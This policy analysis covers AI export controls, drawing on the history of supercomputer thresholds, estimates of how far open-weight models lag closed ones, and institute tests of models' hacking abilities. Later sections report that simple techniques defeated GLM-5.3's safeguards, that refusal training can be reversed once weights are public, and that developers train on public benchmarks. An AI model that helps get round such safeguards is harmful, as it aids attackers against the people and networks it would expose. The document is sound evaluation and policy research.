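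The comparison with 70,000 MTOPS overstates what clusters could do. Goodman and colleagues had left clusters out of the lower limit in 1995 because the networks linking their computers were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, such as analysing a large set of images, but badly on jobs like weather prediction, in which the processors constantly need each other's results. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

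According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone high-performance computer, but the State Department maintained in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible. The technical evidence suggests that the limit had become futile for military computing that is easily split among machines, but could still hinder computing that is not.

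### From 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table shows the performance above which a sale to a tier 3 country needed a licence.

| Date of announcement | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

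The final threshold was nearly a thousand times the one in force in 1993. The last increase began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. In December the White House told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which scored close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available from ten named companies early in 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

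Commerce officials said they had not done a foreign availability assessment because industry had made its case informally. GAO pointed out that the decision would let countries of concern buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves. The United States also acted without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

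Industry correctly predicted that ordinary computers would outgrow the control thresholds, but it got the date wrong. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. An office PC could therefore exceed the level at which a Chinese civilian buyer had needed a licence in 1996. The date matters because a government that lifts a control a year before the product becomes common loses a year in which the control could still have delayed buyers.

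By then officials and manufacturers had been complaining about MTOPS for years. Experts who met in 1997 found that the real performance of delivered computers could differ from their MTOPS scores by a factor of two, and they expected the errors to grow. In February 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFlops, a measure based on trillions of calculations per second, and set a new threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the accompanying report to Congress again did not fully cover foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security.

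### Comparing supercomputers with AI chips and models

Clustering matters even more for AI. Developers routinely train large models on thousands of linked chips, so capping each chip's speed encourages buyers to link more of the slower ones. As in the 1990s, connection speed limits how far this can go, because chips must keep exchanging results during training. A cluster of gaming chips, which are largely uncontrolled, would be the nearest modern equivalent of the linked PCs that worried GAO.

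Thresholds for AI chips also go out of date, so the Stanford recommendation to review them every year still applies. But an upper limit is harder to find for AI chips than it was for supercomputers. An engineer could name the smallest computer that would run a weather model, but BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the AI chip controls by broader aims, such as limiting advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, which have no obvious minimum number of chips.

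Sellers still have an interest in arguing that controls are futile, and they often know the market better than the government does, so the government needs to be able to check their claims. When the companies concerned were asked about the computer industry's 2001 forecast, they did not support it. Anthropic did run tests to support its claim about Fable 5, but it chose the tests itself.

The Stanford method fits published model weights badly. It allowed about two years for a computer to become uncontrollable, as used machines were resold and companies lost track of them. Published weights become uncontrollable immediately, so the lower limit for model capabilities jumps to the level of the best open-weight model on the day that model is released.

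The most advanced AI chips are easier to control than the processors in 1990s computers were. American companies dominated the processor market then too, but the same processors went into workstations and PCs, so the government could not restrict them tightly without restricting much of the ordinary computer trade. In 2000 a civilian buyer in China could import processors rated at up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence, as Johnson told the Senate, and could assemble a computer from them. The most advanced AI chips are a separate product with a narrow supply chain, so a government can control the chip itself, and a buyer who knows how to build a cluster may still be unable to get the parts.

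## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Withholding a closed model delays others only until an open-weight model matches it, so the value of a model export control depends on how long open-weight developers take to catch up. Estimates of this lag from 2025 and 2026 range from under two months to about ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in method.

### Looking back and looking forward

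Capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it, so each level has its own lag. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well, on January 20, 2025. The lag at that level was 130 days.

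The current lag depends on which capability level is chosen, and there are two obvious choices. The backward-looking lag is how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model. Only the backward-looking lag can be measured now, because both of its dates are in the past. Any figure for the forward-looking lag is a forecast, since it depends on a release that hasn't happened yet.

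*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a backward-looking figure for the lag as of December 3, 2026, using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models released at different times. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody could yet know when an open-weight model would reach that score.

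The gap was therefore 93 days in time and 31 points in score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is measured from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's level, so the release of a much better closed model would immediately widen the gap in score but leave the lag unchanged.

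When a government decides whether to withhold a new closed model, it can measure only the backward-looking lag, but the most delay it can add is the forward-looking lag.

In July 2026, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 estimated both lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best Chinese model at the time, the open-weight Kimi K3, matched American models from four to five months earlier. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview in April, and if trends continued, Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14.

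A rough check against later releases suggests that the forecast of 11 months was too long. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI, close to Mythos Preview's estimated 161. By Raschka's figures, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by November 4 at the latest, about five months after Fable 5's release in June and seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. The check is not conclusive, because Kimi K3 did much better on another Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

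Averaging the lags behind recent closed models without forecasting tends to give too low a figure, because the average leaves out closed models that open-weight models have not yet matched. Suppose researchers list every closed model from the past six months and average the lags for those already matched. Every lag in that average will be shorter than six months, whatever the true figure. Researchers can avoid this error by grouping the lags by the date of the open-weight release instead.

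### Turning test scores into odds

To measure lag, researchers need a single scale for models that have taken different tests. CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty on the same scale from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A plain average of scores would make a model that took easy tests look better than an equally good one that took hard tests.

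In CAISI's version, each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their capabilities:

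odds for A / odds for B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

CAISI scores capability in points. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts a 400-point gain at ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said the odds triple with every 200 points, which is nearly the same, at nine times for 400 points.

GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the DeepSeek evaluation, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. The table shows what a ratio of 14 means for tasks of different difficulty.

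| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |

The two models are almost interchangeable on easy tasks, but the closed model is far better on tasks that DeepSeek's model usually fails. This helps explain how a business can find an open-weight model good enough for routine work while a government still sees a large gap at the frontier.

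The formula assumes the ratio is the same for every task, but CAISI's results show the advantage varies by subject. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 79% and 46%. But on problems from a 2024 Princeton mathematics competition, both scored 96%. CAISI's overall figure gives equal weight to five subjects, and in some of them DeepSeek's model had nearly caught up.

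Epoch AI applies the method to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its *Methodology* describes how it estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark separates models well only near its own level of difficulty. Much weaker models all score close to the level of guessing, and much stronger ones all score close to 100%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both at that upper end on the mathematics competition, so it could not have revealed any gap between them.

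ECI points have no natural meaning. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. A lag in months is easier to interpret and can be compared across indexes that use different units.

### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and best open-weight ECI scores since January 2023. Open-weight models reached each score level an average of 3.5 months after closed models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI described this lag as around three months. On any given date, the best open-weight score was an average of 7 points below the best closed score.

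The gap varies widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But for seven weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no measurable gap between Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. Raschka requires a closed model to have scored at least as high, and puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at launch.

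Epoch AI's May 2026 update found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

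CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the same month. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, which the Beijing company Z.ai had published in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

Another way to measure lag is to count the time between the first closed model passing a given score on a benchmark, such as 40%, and the first open-weight model passing it. Repeating this at regular score intervals, usually every five percentage points, on 17 benchmarks gives about 110 usable lags. By mid-2026 they were roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The method is simple but requires some judgement, because few benchmarks cover every important model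 and someone has to decide whether an untested model would have passed the score first.

Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lag is the most recent. The comparison goes back to May 2024, and several of the leading open-weight models in it trailed closed ones by two to six months when their developers published the weights.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ even for the same model, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain their differences. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates lags from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which uses a changing set of current tests. The table compares its results, and scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 from the same index, with other estimates for the same models.

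| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months (ECI) |

Part of the explanation is what the tests cover. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten evaluations that made up the Intelligence Index in October 2026. By scaling01's count in July, short coding problems and tests of agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) made up 58% of the index's weight. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Everyday usefulness may matter most to a company choosing a model, but it is less relevant to a government worried about advanced science. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was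 seven months old.

Lags on narrower tests tend to be longer than Epoch AI's general average of four months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for cybersecurity. Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, included a test of tax work in *DAYJOB*. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% on it, while Claude Fable 5.1, its equal on the Progress Index, scored 32.2%. But Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so the gap between two closed models on a specialized test can be just as wide.

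Developers' own results make the lag look smallest. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores. Developer and independent results differed much less for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reported that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for Opus 5.5.

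Developers can also train for public tests. If they train a model on similar tasks, or leave the actual questions in its training data, its score will rise by more than its general ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, close to the 79% CAISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6.

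Closed developers train for public tests too, but Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, which is one reason it gives that its own estimate of the lag may be too low. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI would instead overstate the lag if exposure to their questions helped closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, even though it counts as a private benchmark, and some ARC-AGI questions may have passed through the systems of companies that test closed models on it.

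Poor hosting can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who don't want to send private questions to a Chinese developer may use an outside company that promises not to keep them. Such companies sometimes run a model with faulty software or the wrong settings, and small losses of performance are hard to notice. Prompts can also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

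Bad hosting probably does not explain the long lags CAISI found, though. CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, used the developers' recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing some of their published scores. The 8-to-10-month lags on private tests are more likely to be affected by bad hosting, because several of those tests relied on outside hosts.

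The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. The backward-looking lag of the best open-weight model is shortest on the day of its release and grows until a better one comes out. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and the figures on the Intelligence Index website are release-day lags. Epoch AI's average for 2026 includes the time between releases, so it would be longer even if the benchmarks and the rule for deciding when a model has caught up were the same.

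All these estimates leave out unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, though it may not have been the final version. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are treated as equally capable, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that level of capability five months after the public had access to it, but more than eight months after Anthropic's staff did.

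Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training. They point out that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. If closed developers wait longer before releasing models, the lag between public releases shrinks even if open-weight developers have made no extra progress.

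Whether to count unreleased models depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the lag behind released closed models is the right measure of what a ban on access would add, because would-be misusers can't get a model that its developer keeps internal. If the aim is to keep a national lead at the frontier, unreleased models are part of that lead, and the lag behind released models understates it.

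### Open versus closed, Chinese versus American

CAISI compares the best publicly released American and Chinese models, while Epoch AI and Raschka compare open-weight and closed ones. People often quote their figures interchangeably because in 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can differ from China's lag behind the frontier. Restricting the 17-benchmark count to Chinese open-weight models changes the lag little from July 2024 onwards, but makes it noticeably longer before then, when the leading open-weight models came from elsewhere. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, the open-closed lag would drop to zero without any Chinese developer having improved. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, including Qwen3-Max. If a closed Chinese model reached the frontier,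 China would have caught up even if the best open-weight model was still months behind.

Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag by this measure would be closer to six months than three.

The open-closed lag is the relevant measure for a control on access to a closed model. The success of a control meant to slow China depends on what Chinese developers can build, including models they don't release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. The lag behind Fable 5.1 was 64 days measured to the release of the weights but 52 days measured to the start of sales, and Moonshot's own engineers must have had the model even earlier.

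### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era. An updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent era. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

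Using new benchmarks for each era makes sense because old ones stop separating the best models. But three eras give only three data points, and the result depends on which model opens an era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own agent benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. A fall from 8.5 months to 6 is much less than a halving. They also report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

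The other evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. In the 17-benchmark count, it was smallest around DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private tests. The two models came out only a month apart, but only R1 was a reasoning model. A single release moved the measured lag by months, so the trend depends heavily on which model it starts from.

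The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is also weak evidence of a widening gap. The October figure averaged the lag over levels of performance since 2023, and the May figure averaged it over days in 2026. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

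The general lag appears to have usually been between three and ten months since 2024, with no clear trend. It is at the lower end for everyday tasks and public tests, and at the upper end for private tests. These estimates are good enough to show that withholding a two-year-old closed model would add almost no delay to general capabilities, but an official in December 2026 couldn't use them to determine whether withholding Fable 5.2 would add three months or nine.

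A steady lag would keep open-weight models behind closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Each task becomes cheap once an open-weight model can do it, but by then closed models can do others. A government that withholds the newest closed models could then keep adding a few months of delay, as long as it keeps moving the control to newer models.

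## The gap in dangerous capabilities

A government that withholds a model to prevent misuse is worried about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. How long the control will work depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in those abilities. The general lag is a poor guide to this, because an open-weight model can be close to the best closed models at office work and far behind them at hacking, or the other way round. British and American institutes have measured the lag in hacking in some detail, but there is very little comparable evidence for biology.

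### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the hacking lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as cryptography or finding software flaws. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. The easiest 18 suit a technical person who is new to security, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

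In the other kind of test, a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts.

On the short tasks, at all four difficulty levels, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

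CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, had tested the same model that month, so GLM-5.2 has four lags that can be compared.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
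| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by less in hacking than in general capability. An official who relied on the general lag would have overestimated the protection from a control on hacking ability by two months.

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new. AISI also gives the network result less weight than the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. It may have lacked a hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan, and an attacker who wants a model to work unsupervised needs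 it to have both.

Open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind closed models, but AISI warned that this did not predict how soon they would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

AISI also calculated the tests' cost at the developers' advertised prices. The table pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it matched on the short tasks.

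| Model | Cost per short task | Cost of one full run on the network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | About $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | About $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | About $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they exclude harder tasks that one model might have needed several attempts to solve. Someone could pay for about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated runs help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it lacks an ability the attack requires.

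### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together a week after Moonshot launched it in July, before the company published the weights. The model reached step 17 of the simulated network on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get towards a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It covers 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the best models reached it on 20 flaws on average.

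Kimi K3 completed the whole network simulation once in ten attempts, which its average does not show. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times in ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Real networks are often harder, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers deliberately included. A success rate of one in ten would be less useful to an attacker in practice than it looks here, since nine failures on a real network might alert the owner.

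An open-weight model with much stronger exploit skills appeared within weeks. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically for security work, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety testing (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that in Anthropic's tests, the published model was strong at building complete exploits by itself. That ability had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier.

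Other testers also found a large improvement, though not parity with the best closed models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests*, 2026). Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

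In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Barry and a colleague based this estimate on a version of the ECI built only from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (released in March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both released in April). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

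Epoch AI's figure looks longer than AISI's 4 to 7 months mainly because Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks. On its release day, GLM-5.3 was roughly 4 to 6 months behind.

It is harder to say whether hacking lags more than general ability does. Epoch AI and Raschka estimate lags in general ability of four and three months, both shorter than the October estimate for hacking. But these estimates cover different dates and models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability. The difference between the two lags evidently varies.

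If the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had stayed in force, it could have delayed criminals' access to a model as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks by only four days, until GLM-5.2 came out. They would have had to wait about eleven weeks for GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without help but still scored below Mythos Preview.

People disagree about how much harm the spread of this ability has done. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed after GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument, though nervously, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). One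 reason Lambert gives is that an exploit is only one part of a successful attack. If that is right, withholding the ability prevents less harm than the test scores suggest. But a couple of months is a short time to judge this, since victims may not notice a break-in until much later.

### Why a dangerous skill can trail general ability

The hardest hacking tasks require a model to combine several abilities without a serious mistake. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic was most concerned by its ability to turn those flaws into parts of an attack and put the parts together.

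Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time will finish about one attempt in ten, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about seven in ten. Kimi K3 and the best closed model have roughly those completion rates on AISI's network. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so the percentages are only an illustration. On a benchmark of short, separate tasks, two such models would score 93% and 99% and look almost equal.

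Benchmarks that have become too easy also hide part of the gap, as the mathematics competition did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on graduate-level science questions, but they scored 39% and 66% on a set of difficult hacking challenges. The gap was even wider on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, where they scored 42% and 80%. At least part of GLM-5.2's shortfall in hacking therefore probably comes from a general weakness in long, difficult programming work.

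Earlier models showed the same pattern. A table from NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, compares the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, both from 2025. Kimi scored slightly higher on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93% to 92%, but much lower on the hacking problems in Cybench, 40% to 74%.

The gap also depends on what developers train for. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026), a Japanese news report. A developer that prioritizes security can catch up much faster in hacking than in general capabilities, so a lag measured before such a release may soon be out of date.

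Distillation may be another reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this fits Kimi K3's weak exploit results. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone copying its public answers would get Fable 5's general ability but only Opus 4.8's hacking ability. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of exploit writing, while Mythos Preview scored nearly 10. If the accusation is true, restricting what a closed model will answer can slow the spread of a dangerous skill even when the developer can't stop people from copying the model's other abilities. But the accusation is unproven, and Kimi K3 could have done badly on exploits because Moonshot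 hadn't trained for them.

### Safeguards once the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban accounts, filter requests or repair a failed safeguard on other people's copies. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai can guarantee the screening and monitoring only on its own service. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those on Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI also found weaknesses in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of a set of openly malicious requests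 but none of ten longer tasks that involved building exploits.

Safeguards also make the lag harder to interpret. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

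If a closed model's safeguards work well, an export control adds little protection against ordinary criminals, because the model already refuses to help them. The control adds the most protection when the safeguards are weak and no open-weight model has the same ability. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards on two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the developers can still fix these weaknesses.

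Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. This protection doesn't depend on controlling access, so it can still work after the model is published. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included.

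The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its improvement over Kimi K3, solving 81% compared with 33.3%. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, across hundreds of kinds of task. The new model also started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking.

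Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But an attacker could therefore download a better model for the purpose from DeepSeek.

### Biology

There is far less evidence on biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of the biology tasks that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's account does not give a separate lag for biology. SaferAI's finding covers one model, and there are no earlier measurements to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

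CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail. It answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily the model answers, not how much it could help someone make a weapon. A confident, detailed answer could be useless to that person or even set them back.

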